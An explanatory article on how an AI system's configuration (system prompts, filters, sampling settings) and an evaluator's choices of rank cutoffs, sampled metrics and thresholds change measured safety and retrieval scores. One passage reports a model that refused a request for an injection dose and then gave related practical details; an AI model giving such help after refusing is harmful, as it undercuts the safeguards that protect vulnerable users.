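# Safety evaluations run at settings that users never deploy

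## How the settings of an AI system enter its safety score

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system produces output that its developer or the public doesn't want, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to a suicidal user. The evaluator sends the system a set of prompts, grades the answers and publishes a rate. Most current evaluations test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use these models inside products that add instructions, search tools, filters and numerical settings, and the evaluator has to decide how to set each of these before running the test. The evaluator's choices often differ from the product's, and the effect on measured safety ranges from almost none to large, though readers usually take the published rate as a fact about the model.

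### One request on its way through a system

When a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, the product adds a *system prompt* before the question reaches the model. This is a set of standing instructions, written by the company that runs the product, which the user normally never sees. A developer who reaches the model through an API (the interface by which other programs call it) may send no system prompt. A search component may also fetch documents and add them alongside the question. Whoever sets up the system decides whether to switch that component on, which collection it searches and how many documents it adds.

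The model then processes all of this as one long text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine these probabilities for any given text. The weights alone don't determine the answer, because a sampling rule picks each token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. The settings at this step are the length limit and the temperature, a number that makes the picks more random as it increases.

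Some products generate several answers and keep one, so the number of answers and the rule for choosing among them are both settings. A filter, often a second, smaller model, may then score the chosen answer for danger and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. For answers that pass, a designer has decided how much to show, which warnings to include, and whether to offer a retry button.

A *configuration* is everything apart from the model's weights that determines how the system answers. It includes the *scaffold*, which is the program that splits a task into steps or calls tools, and the software that serves the model. A *deployed configuration* is one used to answer real users. One model usually has many deployed configurations, because every developer who builds a product on it creates another.

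Companies now sell configurations as products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general release and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos, which is for vetted organisations. It kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

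The filter has already caused trouble for outside testers. With the earlier Fable 5, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests that the safeguards caught. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted those answers in its score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. These tests measured ability, not safety, but safety testers also have to decide whether they are testing the model or the product.

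### Refusal tests, judges and rates

The simplest safety evaluation is a *refusal test*. The evaluator collects prompts that a system should refuse, sends each one to the system and records whether the answer helps with the request. Reading every answer by hand is slow, so a *judge* labels the answers. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions, and sometimes a simple rule that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that".

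A safety score depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) labels an answer harmful only if it contains usable information that materially helps with the harmful request; refusals, corrections and broad discussion count as safe. To check the judge, one author read 624 answers without seeing its labels and found 366 harmful and 258 safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a judge that grades answers from 1 (refuses or fails to help) to 5 (the fullest possible help), so calculating the share of unsafe answers requires choosing the grade at which an answer counts as unsafe. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI used language models to grade whether an output broke its policy.

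Once each answer has a label, the *unsafe-response rate* is an average. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) writes it, in effect, as

$$\text{unsafe-response rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\text{the judge labels answer } i \text{ unsafe}],$$

where M is the number of prompts and the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Fifty unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts make 5%. Small conventions shift the figure. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) leaves disputed answers out of the denominator, so that 50 unsafe, 900 safe and 50 disputed answers would make 5.3%. It also counts three empty responses as safe refusals.

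A system that refused every prompt would have an unsafe-response rate of zero but would be useless, so evaluators often also report an *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless prompts that the system refuses. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser* also reports how often the model refuses harmful prompts, since a safe answer can be either a refusal or a reply that engages with the prompt but contains nothing dangerous.

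Judges' mistakes distort the measured rate of unsafe answers most when the true rate is low. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts, and the judge misses a tenth of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers. The measured rate is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, mostly from false alarms.

### The score as a function of the configuration

Hold the prompts and the judge fixed, write *c* for the configuration, and call the unsafe-response rate *r(c)*. (Sampling is partly random, so strictly *r(c)* is an average over repeated runs, and a single test estimates it.) A benchmark result is the value of this function at one point, the configuration that the evaluator happened to run. Users sit at many points. If a share *w<sub>j</sub>* of them use configuration *c<sub>j</sub>*, and all send the same mix of prompts, the rate across all users is

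$$\sum_j w_j\, r(c_j).$$

The benchmark figure equals this sum if *r* is flat, or by luck. Otherwise it does not.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports safety scores for four models under two settings. The company sent each model harmful single-message prompts, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, through the API with no system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its consumer chat site. The card reports the percentage of responses that its graders counted as harmless; the table below shows the percentage counted as harmful, which is 100 minus that figure.

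| Model | API, no system prompt | Consumer chat site |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

For Fable 5.1 the rate falls by a factor of eleven, with no change to the weights. Fable 5.1 also moves from worst of the four models on the bare API to level with the best on the chat site, where it is clearly ahead of Opus 5. So whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 is safer depends on the configuration. Over-refusal for Fable 5.1 rises slightly in the safer setting, from 0% to 0.34%.

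The 5.33% reflects conservative grading. Many of the flagged answers came from conversations about illegal drugs in which the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Neither column matches what a customer gets, because Anthropic ran both without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The company also encourages API developers to put safety instructions in their own system prompts, and each developer who does so creates another value of *c* that the card reports no result for.

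Developers also change the configuration to fix safety problems. In its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described regressions in the model's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, along with weaknesses in child safety. It addressed these largely by updating the chat site's system prompt and left training fixes for later releases. Anyone who used the same weights without that prompt did not get the fix.

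### Why a score need not transfer

The general argument behind such cases comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. ("Alignment" here means, roughly, how well a system's behaviour fits what people want from it.) They write deployed behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding in a broad sense (prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface, tools) and *C* is the context: who the users are, what the task is and who oversees it.

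Their example is a pair of clinical systems built on the same weights. Deployment A passes a clinician's question straight to the model and returns the first response. Deployment B requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Given a question about a drug interaction, A answers it directly, while B identifies the missing information and waits for it before making a recommendation. A test that examines only the weights must return the same result for both deployments, so it cannot be used to predict which behaviour a patient will get. Statisticians would say that behaviour (*B*) is not identifiable from the weights (*M*). Inferring behaviour from the weights requires holding *S* and *C* fixed, or showing that they have no effect.

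This argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that scores always transfer, and it can be imaginary. The clinical pair is a thought experiment, and it favors the argument, because a wrapper that forces the model to ask questions will of course produce more questions. The argument doesn't establish how much *r(c)* differs between configurations. The difference could be eleven-fold or too small to detect.

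(The notation here does not quite match theirs. Vishwarupe and colleagues count decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, as part of the model level, whereas *c* includes the sampling settings. And *c* leaves out most of their *C*, since a developer does not set who the users are.)

In a small experiment reported in the paper, researchers gave 15 prompts to three models under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which system prompt had been used, scored several traits, including how much each answer helped the user check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. One system prompt asked for exactly that kind of help. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four. On this trait, a score for GPT-4o at one setting would therefore have carried over to the other three, but a score for Claude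 would not. The experiment used few prompts, and helping a user check an answer is quite different from refusing a dangerous request, but the result suggests that whether a score carries over can depend on the model as well as the setting.

Larger studies have found effects of very different sizes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored about 60,000 answers from six models and found that two common scaffolds moved average measured safety by less than two percentage points, while a third lowered it by 7.3. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which covers 34 models, found that the deployment condition was the dominant source of variation in both accuracy and safety. These results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Gringras varied the program around the model, while the clinical study's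 conditions included whether the model was given good medical evidence, so there is no reason to expect a single number for the effect of configuration.

Researchers can still predict how a model will behave once deployed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified conversations from an earlier model's deployment, kept the opening of each and had a new model write the next reply. The rate of misbehaviour in those replies was an informative forecast of the rate after release, and a better one than the rate in conversations researchers had picked for being adversarial.

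Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a developer's existing monitoring of its live products is not enough, because clicks, retention and task completion measure whether the product serves the company, not whether users can catch its errors.

### Three reasons for testing somewhere else

Evaluators end up at configurations that users do not run for three quite different reasons, and only the first is hard to defend.

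The first reason is convenience. The default settings are already in place, the prompts already exist in English, and the full-size model is available on somebody else's server. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) examines the possible consequences in medicine. Clinics with little money may need models small enough for cheap hardware, often after quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, and their patients may not speak English. All six models in the study answered competently in English. A developer could release such a model as safe without testing it in the language or at the precision its users will use, and the paper calls the resulting claim "not false so much as inapplicable".

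Comparability is a much better reason. *RAS* (2026) compares versions of models using greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token), a limit of 512 new tokens and the same judge throughout, so that a difference between two versions cannot come from a difference in settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that laboratories need comparable numbers, but think the field has sacrificed validity to get them. They propose that evaluators choose a few realistic scaffolds and hold those fixed. The Anthropic figures give their case some support. Identical settings make a comparison fair at those settings, but the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 reversed at the next setting.

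Finally, an evaluator may look for the worst case. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 without safeguards when it wants to know what the underlying model can do. OpenAI does something similar with prompts instead of settings. The test in its GPT-5.6 report uses cases that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A high rate from such a test can serve as an upper limit if the evaluator has found the worst configuration, which it can only know by measuring some of the others. The rate does not predict what ordinary users will see.

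## Rank cutoffs in search evaluation

Search engineers faced this problem long before refusal tests existed. A search engine can return thousands of ranked results, but hardly anyone reads past the first few. Evaluators therefore score only the results down to a chosen rank k, called the *cutoff*. The product also has a cutoff, perhaps three results on a phone or ten on a desktop page. The two cutoffs often differ, and the evaluator's choice of k can change which of two search engines scores higher.

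### Three scores and two search engines

To score a list, an evaluator has to know which documents are relevant to the query, usually because human assessors have read and labelled them. *Precision at k* is the share of the top k results that are relevant. *Recall at k* is the share of all the relevant documents that appear in the top k. If R is the number of relevant documents in the whole collection,

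$$P@k = \frac{\text{relevant results in the top } k}{k}, \qquad \text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant results in the top } k}{R}.$$

Neither score depends on the order of results within the top k. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG, does:

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} G(i)/\log_2(1+i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} G^*(i)/\log_2(1+i)}.$$

Here G(i) is the gain from the result at rank i. It is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for any other, or the assessors' grade if they gave grades. G\*(i) is the gain at rank i of an ideal list, which puts the best documents first. The logarithm discounts results further down the list, so a result at rank 1 counts in full, one at rank 3 counts half, and one at rank 7 counts a third.

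Suppose a collection holds 20 documents relevant to a query. Search engine A returns relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 15 to 22. Search engine B returns them only at ranks 4 to 10. Each cell below gives A's score, then B's.

| Cutoff | Precision (A / B) | Recall (A / B) | nDCG (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 0.67 / 0 | 0.10 / 0 | 0.77 / 0 |
| k = 10 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.53 |
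| k = 22 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.34 |

A wins at 3, B wins at 10, and A wins again at 22. By precision, B is ahead from rank 6 to rank 18; by nDCG, which gives A more credit for its strong start, only from rank 8 to rank 17. (For a single query and a given k, precision and recall always agree on the winner, because they divide the same counts by numbers that are the same for both engines.)

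All of these scores are correct. A is better for someone who looks at three results on a phone, B is better for someone who reads a full page of ten, and A is better again for a patent examiner who works through 22. If the assessors had labelled harmful pages instead of relevant ones, the scores would measure safety, and the safer engine would depend on how many results the page displays.

### Scoring past the judged documents

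Evaluators don't score the whole ranked list, mainly because nobody has read all of it. Assessors are expensive and web collections are enormous, so the organisers of shared test collections use *pooling*. They gather ranked lists from many systems, take the top d documents from each, where d is the *pooling depth*, and have assessors judge only those. When a system later returns a document that nobody judged, evaluators usually count it as irrelevant.

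In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, Lu, Moffat and Culpepper (2016) studied what happens when the depth to which search results are judged differs from the depth to which they are scored. They used four collections from TREC, a long-running series of shared search evaluations. Assessors had judged two of them to depth 100. The other two came from the large ClueWeb crawls of the web and had minimum judging depths of 12 and 20. The researchers compared the systems whose result lists had formed the pools, between 21 and 42 for each collection.

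One of their measures is *discriminative power*, the share of all pairs of systems for which a statistical test finds a significant difference. The other measures compare the scores at another depth with those at the pooling depth. *Coverage* is the share of the significant differences at the pooling depth that are still significant at the other depth, and the *inversion ratio* is the share for which the two systems are in the opposite order there. For example, if 35 of the 45 pairs among ten systems differ significantly at the pooling depth, and 28 of those 35 still do at another depth, coverage is 80%.

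The table gives the results for average precision, a common score that averages the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears. The news collection has judgments to depth 100. For this test, the researchers cut the 2010 ClueWeb collection's judgments to depth 10. The two entries of 100% are so by definition, since they compare the reference with itself.

| Evaluation depth k | News: discriminative power | News: coverage | ClueWeb: discriminative power | ClueWeb: coverage |
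|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 31.1% | 30.0% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 75.3% | 52.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 66.9% | 100% | 49.5% | 79.3% |
| 1,000 | 68.4% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 77.5% |

On the news collection, evaluating more of the ranking helps up to a point and then makes no difference. On ClueWeb, it helps down to the depth at which the relevance judgments stop. Past that depth, more than a fifth of the earlier findings disappear, and a few reverse (1.8% for average precision at depth 1,000, and 6.7% for a related score, the Q-measure).

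The ClueWeb judgments are shallow, and they also miss many relevant documents. When assessors extended the pool from depth 4 to depth 10, more than a quarter of the newly judged documents were relevant, so many more remained unjudged. Lu and colleagues thought that judging the rest of the systems' top 50 might double the number of known relevant documents. These gaps particularly hurt new search engines, which can score lower for finding good pages that no earlier engine had found. When the researchers removed one system's contribution from the pool and then scored that system, its nDCG fell by about 1% on the news collection and by 18.5% on the 2009 ClueWeb collection. When they removed a whole group of related systems, the drop on ClueWeb was 41.8%.

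Some scores cope better than others. *Rank-biased precision* assumes a user who reads the first result and moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability p:

$$\text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_{i \ge 1} G(i)\, p^{\,i-1}.$$

In rank-biased precision, where p is the probability that a user goes on to the next result, the ranks below k carry exactly p<sup>k</sup> of the total weight, so an evaluator who stops at k can calculate how much the score could still rise. The ranks below 10 carry 11% of the weight for an impatient user (p = 0.8) and 60% for a patient one (p = 0.95). Average precision and nDCG have no such simple bound, because both depend on relevant documents that may not have been found yet.

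Lu and colleagues conclude that scores of this kind are more stable than average precision and nDCG as the depth changes. Their figures strongly support this for the impatient user: coverage on ClueWeb stayed at 97.8% at every reported depth from 40 onward, with no inversions. The support is weaker for the patient user, because coverage fell to 79.6%, about as far as for average precision, although only 1% of the differences reversed. Scores of this kind do show how much unjudged documents could add. On the same collection, with judgments to depth 20, the patient user's average score was 0.27 and unjudged documents could have added up to 0.19.

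The cutoff k in nDCG determines how much weight each rank gets, as well as how many results are scored, so nDCG at 10 is not just a less expensive approximation of nDCG at 100. If there are enough relevant documents to fill the list, the first result accounts for 34% of the total weight at k = 5, 22% at k = 10 and 14% at k = 20. Raising k therefore shifts weight down the list, possibly onto documents that nobody has judged. According to the paper, nDCG at two distant cutoffs should count as two different metrics, with no more reason to agree than any other two.

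It therefore advises researchers to use standard depths, fix them before the experiment and not change them afterwards. They should avoid scoring deeper than the pool unless someone has shown that the collection supports it, and they should describe the exact computation or name the tool and its options. Fixing the depth in advance matters because a researcher who built either Engine A or Engine B could find a respectable-looking cutoff at which it scores higher than the other.

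The way an evaluation tool breaks ties can also affect how systems rank. Search systems often give several documents the same score, and the standard TREC program sorts tied documents by label in reverse alphabetical order. When Lu and colleagues instead kept the order in which each system had submitted its results, about one in eight pairs of systems changed places in one early TREC exercise, though the effect was tiny in most years.

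### Deeper lists for comparing recommenders

Evaluators must also choose a cutoff for recommender systems, which suggest films or books without a query. Judgments are even scarcer here than in search because no assessor can decide whether a stranger will like a film. Evaluators instead hide some of each user's past ratings, ask the system for a ranked list and check whether the hidden favourites appear in it.

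In *On the Robustness and Discriminative Power of Information Retrieval Metrics*, Valcarce, Bellogín and colleagues (2018) built 21 recommenders, from a random baseline to several kinds of matrix factorisation, and ran them on film, book and beer ratings. They hid 20% of each user's ratings and counted a hidden item as relevant if the user had given it at least 4 out of 5. They scored every system at cutoffs from 5 to 100.

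To test robustness, the researchers randomly deleted hidden ratings from the test data, down to 5% of the original number, with 50 random samples at each size. In another experiment they removed the most popular items, up to a fifth of the catalogue. Each time they ranked the 21 systems again and compared the new order with the order from the full data. To test discriminative power, they ran a significance test on every pair of systems. Deeper cutoffs did better on all of these tests, and the researchers recommend scoring about 100 recommendations in offline experiments unless there is a strong reason to stop at 5 or 10. They also note that users seldom consider more than the top few.

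A likely explanation is sample size. A list of five gives each user few chances to produce a hit, so a few chance placements can move the average. When the group extended the study two years later, test ratings covered on average only 5% of a system's top 100 films and 1.4% of its top 100 beers. A longer list includes more of these rated items. But on the beer collection, where a few products attract a large share of the ratings, removing a small percentage of the most popular items substantially changed the order of the systems even at a cutoff of 100.

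This seems to contradict the ClueWeb result, where going past the judged documents made the evaluation worse. The results probably differ because the missing labels are distributed differently. In a pool, everything down to rank d has a label, and labels become scarce below that. In the recommender tests, the choice of which ratings to hide did not depend on any system's ranking, so labels are sparse throughout a list of 100. Going deeper therefore adds mostly unlabeled documents on ClueWeb, but in the recommender tests it adds items that are about as sparsely labeled as those higher in the list.

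In these experiments, the choice of cutoff also had little effect on the order of the systems. For nDCG on the film data, the order at 5 and the order at 100 had a rank correlation of 0.90, so about ten of the 210 pairs of systems changed places. The largest change was between precision at 5 and precision at 100, where the correlation was 0.76 and about 25 pairs changed places. The reversal between A and B is for a single query, and averaging over 6,000 users removes most such reversals, but not all. Those that remain can matter to a developer choosing between two good systems, who may care only about the order of that pair.

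### What users prefer

Robustness and discriminative power describe how consistently a score separates systems, and measuring them doesn't involve asking users anything. A score could therefore separate two search engines with high statistical confidence based on the quality of results that nobody looks at.

Sirotkin's doctoral thesis from Düsseldorf, *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2012), tested whether evaluation scores match users' preferences. He had 31 students submit queries for things they wanted to know, and used 42 queries in all. For each query, he fetched the top 50 results from Yahoo and made two lists, one in Yahoo's order and one shuffled. Students saw the two lists side by side without branding, with left and right positions assigned at random. They browsed as far as they liked and said which list was better. They also rated individual results on a six-point scale. Sirotkin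 could then compute any score at any cutoff from 1 to 10 and check whether the student had preferred the higher-scoring list.

His measure of agreement, the *preference identification ratio*, covers the cases in which the student had a preference. A correct prediction counts 1, a tie counts one half and a wrong prediction counts 0, so coin-flipping would average 0.5. For precision, the ratio was about 0.70 at a cutoff of 1, rose to 0.90 at a cutoff of 6 and then declined. These figures somewhat overstate the metric's performance because they use the most favourable rule at each cutoff for how small a difference to treat as a tie. Most of the other scores also rose, levelled off and then fell. Sirotkin had expected only to find the point where judging one more result stopped being worth the effort, and was surprised that the extra judgments made the predictions worse.

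He explains this with the example of a user who wants one particular website. If one list has it at rank 1 and the other at rank 10, the user will prefer the first list, but precision at 10 is the same for both. More generally, Yahoo's results were better than the shuffled ones only down to about rank 5. Below that, the two lists were equally good on average, so counting further ranks added noise. Because the predictions were already mostly right, noise could turn more of them wrong than right.

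When nDCG gave all ranks equal weight, agreement started to fall after a cutoff of 5. With the usual logarithmic discount, it held up until a cutoff of about 8, and when the weight fell in proportion to rank, or faster, it did not decline. A steep discount gives the bottom of the list so little weight that including it doesn't reduce agreement.

Sirotkin calls the study small and most of its conclusions preliminary. Only two of the 42 queries were searches for a particular site, against the 10% to 25% that he cites for ordinary web search. A real list against its own shuffle is also an odd comparison, because both contain results from the same top 50, and users rated the shuffled list at least as good for over 40% of queries. Two rival engines might well differ at rank 9. Agreement peaked at about 0.92 when the same student supplied both the ratings and the preference, but at only 0.80 when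 they came from different people, as they usually do in practice. The rise and fall in agreement may therefore not occur at the same ranks elsewhere, or at all.

Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it fits the recommender results if we separate two purposes of evaluation. To find out which of two systems is better, an evaluator needs a score with little noise, which a deep cutoff often provides. Measuring what people get requires the cutoff at which they stop, even if the score there is noisy and takes more queries to estimate precisely. Both scores can come from the same ranked lists, so publishing the score at the users' cutoff alongside the deeper one takes almost no extra work as long as the judgments exist.

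### Ranking against a random sample

Recommender researchers use another shortcut, which changes the meaning of k but not its value. A real catalogue can hold tens of millions of items, and ranking all of them for every test user takes a lot of computing. Many papers instead have the system rank only one item that the user is known to have chosen and a small random sample of other items, often 100. The test counts a hit if the chosen item makes the top 10. The result is called a *sampled metric*.

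Consider a catalogue of 10,000 items in which the system ranks the chosen item 100th. In use, a top-10 list would never show it. Now draw 100 random competitors. About 1% of the catalogue ranks above the chosen item, so on average about one of the 100 competitors does too, and the item lands near rank 2:

$$1 + 100 \times \frac{99}{9999} \approx 2.$$

It passes the top-10 test almost every time. An item would have to rank around 900th in the full catalogue to land at rank 10 in the sample on average, so the "top 10" test measures something closer to "top 900".

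Ranking the chosen item against a random sample of competitors instead of the full catalogue can change which system scores higher, as well as inflate scores. Suppose recommender X ranks the chosen item 5th for half of its users and 5,000th for the other half, while Y ranks it 100th for everyone. With the full catalogue, X has a hit rate of 50% in the top 10 and Y has 0%. Against 100 random competitors, X still has 50%, but Y has almost 100%.

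Krichene and Rendle raised this problem in 2020, calling sampled metrics inconsistent with the full ones. They advised researchers to avoid sampled metrics where possible, which set off a long dispute in the field, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022). The problem can be partly corrected. For the hit rate, earlier work by Li's group had found a roughly linear relation between a cutoff in the sample and the corresponding cutoff in the full catalogue, so researchers can at least label a sampled score with the full-catalogue cutoff it corresponds to. Other methods estimate the full ranks from the sampled ones.

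However, no estimate can recover information that the sample never contained. With 100 items drawn from 10,000, the resolution is about 1% of the catalogue. An item that comes first in the sample is probably somewhere in the top 100 or so, but the evaluator can't tell whether it is in the top 50. Li and colleagues call this the blind spot, and it covers the ranks that users see. They propose that when the chosen item comes first in its sample, the evaluator doubles the sample and ranks again, until the item loses first place or the sample reaches a set maximum. This limits the extra computation to items that came first in the initial small sample.

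Real systems can change places, as X and Y do, when they are tested on a sample of items instead of the full catalogue. In *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ranked eight recommendation methods both ways on 23 categories of Amazon products. For precision at 10, the correlation between the two orders averaged 0.67 with 10 random competitors, 0.72 with 50 and 0.80 with 100. The low correlation with 10 competitors is unsurprising, because 10 competitors plus the user's own items make a list barely longer than the cutoff. Even with 100 competitors, between two and three of the 28 pairs of methods came out in the wrong order. Some researchers draw popular items more often to make the test harder, but this gave a correlation of only 0.61 with 100 competitors. Zhao and colleagues advise against sampled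 metrics on small datasets and suggest about 1,000 competitors where sampling is unavoidable.

*Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Liu, 2025), a thesis from Helsinki, reports that sampled and full metrics agreed more closely than earlier studies had found, and that sampled metrics may separate systems better and suffer less from popularity bias. These findings are consistent with the argument from X and Y, which shows that a reversal is possible. How often one happens depends on which systems people build, and few recommenders are as lopsided as X.

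But good agreement about the order of systems would not make a sampled hit rate a measure of how often users find what they want. Liu makes the related point that deployed systems choose from the entire catalogue or from a set of candidates selected for the user, never from a random handful. The sampled metric may be another that is good for comparing systems but useless for describing how they perform in use.

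### When a language model reads the results

All of these scores assume a person who reads a list from the top and stops at some point. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component adds the top k passages to a language model's prompt, so the model reads the passages and the user may never see them.

This makes the choice of cutoff easier in one respect. With human readers, k is a guess about patience, and it varies from person to person. In a RAG system it is a number in the developer's code. If the program sends eight passages, then 8 is the right cutoff for describing that product, and nDCG at 100 describes passages that the model never receives. (Systems that choose their own stopping point for each query have no single k to match.)

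The logarithmic discount is harder to justify for a model, because it represents a reader's falling attention and a model processes every passage in its prompt. Models may still use passages unevenly depending on position, but that effect has to be measured for each model and prompt, and it may not decline logarithmically from the first passage to the last. The natural starting point is to score the k retrieved passages as a set, using precision and recall at k, with no credit for order.

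Counting relevant passages one at a time is not enough either, because the model needs the set to contain an answer. Take the question of whether a town spent more on roads this year than last. One search component returns five passages that all give this year's figure. Another returns one passage with each year's figure and three about something else. If the assessors count any passage with one of the two figures as relevant, precision at 5 is 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and nDCG favours the first as well. Only the second set lets the model answer. A score that fits the task would list the facts an answer requires and compute

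$$\text{coverage@}k = \frac{\text{required facts supported by at least one of the } k \text{ passages}}{\text{required facts}},$$

which is 0.5 for the first set and 1 for the second. Duplicates add nothing to it. A person with the first list could simply search again, but a model in a system that searches only once has to work with what it received.

Coverage never falls as k grows, so coverage alone would always favour sending more passages, even though they can make the answer worse. A passage at rank 8 has no effect on a person who stops reading at rank 3, but an eighth passage in a prompt can change what the model does with the other seven. Retrieval scores can't show how additional documents affect a model's safety. In their usual form, precision, recall and nDCG also give zero gain to both an off-topic passage and one that recommends a dangerous dose. A person may recognise the dangerous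 passage and skip it, but a model instructed to answer from the supplied passages may repeat it. An evaluator who cares about safety therefore has to count dangerous passages separately, at the cutoff the product uses.

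## Decision thresholds in legal search and content moderation

A rank cutoff keeps the top k items, however good or bad they are, while a safety filter acts on every item whose score reaches a threshold. For example, a moderation filter might score posts from 0 to 1 by how likely they are to be harmful and block everything at 0.5 or above. At a threshold of 0.9, the same filter would block fewer harmless posts but miss more harmful ones. A system's *operating point* is the threshold it runs at and the resulting error rates. Evaluators often report a metric that ignores the threshold, and that metric can improve while the filter's decisions get worse.

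### From scores to decisions

Two rates describe what a filter does at a threshold τ:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{harmful items scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all harmful items}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{harmless items scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all harmless items}}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags. Both rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. More simply, the AUROC is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless item in which the harmful item has the higher score, a definition that *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) writes as a formula. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

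The area under the ROC curve is the average true positive rate across false positive rates from 0% to 100%. An operator who will accept blocking at most 1% of harmless posts uses only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is 1% or lower. Half of the full range is above 50%, where the filter would block most harmless posts and nobody would run it.

An imaginary filter, Alpha, ranks 80% of the harmful items above every harmless one and the other 20% below every harmless one. A second imaginary filter, Beta, ranks all the harmful items together, above 80% of the harmless items and below the other 20%.

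| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmful items caught if the filter may flag only 1% of harmless ones | 80% | 0% |
| Harmless items flagged if the filter must catch every harmful one | 100% | 20% |

Alpha suits a public chatbot that must not annoy its users, while Beta suits someone who has to catch everything, and each is useless for the other purpose. The AUROC doesn't distinguish between them or show an operator where to set the threshold, as the tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) also points out.

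### Where to stop in a lawsuit

Lawyers faced this problem early. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and reviewers paid by the hour read the candidates. They can't use a ranked list of millions of documents until someone decides how far down to read.

The Legal Track at TREC tested legal search systems on about seven million documents from tobacco companies. Each test request came with a Boolean query (keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT) of the kind that lawyers for the two sides might negotiate. In 2007, the organisers compared systems on their top B documents, where B was the number of documents matching the Boolean query. This was fair because every system was judged on the same number of documents, but B had little to do with how many documents were relevant. B averaged 5,004 that year, while the estimated number of relevant documents averaged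 16,904. On a request with those numbers, a perfect system stopped at B would have found about 30% of the relevant documents.

For 2008 the organisers required each team to name its own cutoff K for every request. Oard, Hedin and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, give two reasons. Teams could now show that they could return a better set than the Boolean query did, and a real system has to hand over a set of documents, not an endless ranking. The new score was *F1 at K*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at that cutoff. If T is the number of relevant documents in the top K and R is the number in the whole collection, it simplifies to

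$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2T}{K + R}.$$

Stopping too early keeps T small, and stopping too late makes K large. Recall alone never penalises a team for padding its list.

The University of Waterloo's entries show how much the choice of K mattered. Six of them have identical results on every reported measure that ignores K, so they evidently contain the same ranking. The figures below are averages over 26 requests, so F1 can be lower than both precision and recall.

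| Average K | Precision | Recall | F1 at K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,004 | 0.529 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 7,419 | 0.416 | 0.158 | 0.130 |
| 13,842 | 0.373 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| 25,000 | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.175 |
| 40,402 (K = B) | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.201 |
| 99,999 | 0.210 | 0.555 | 0.220 |

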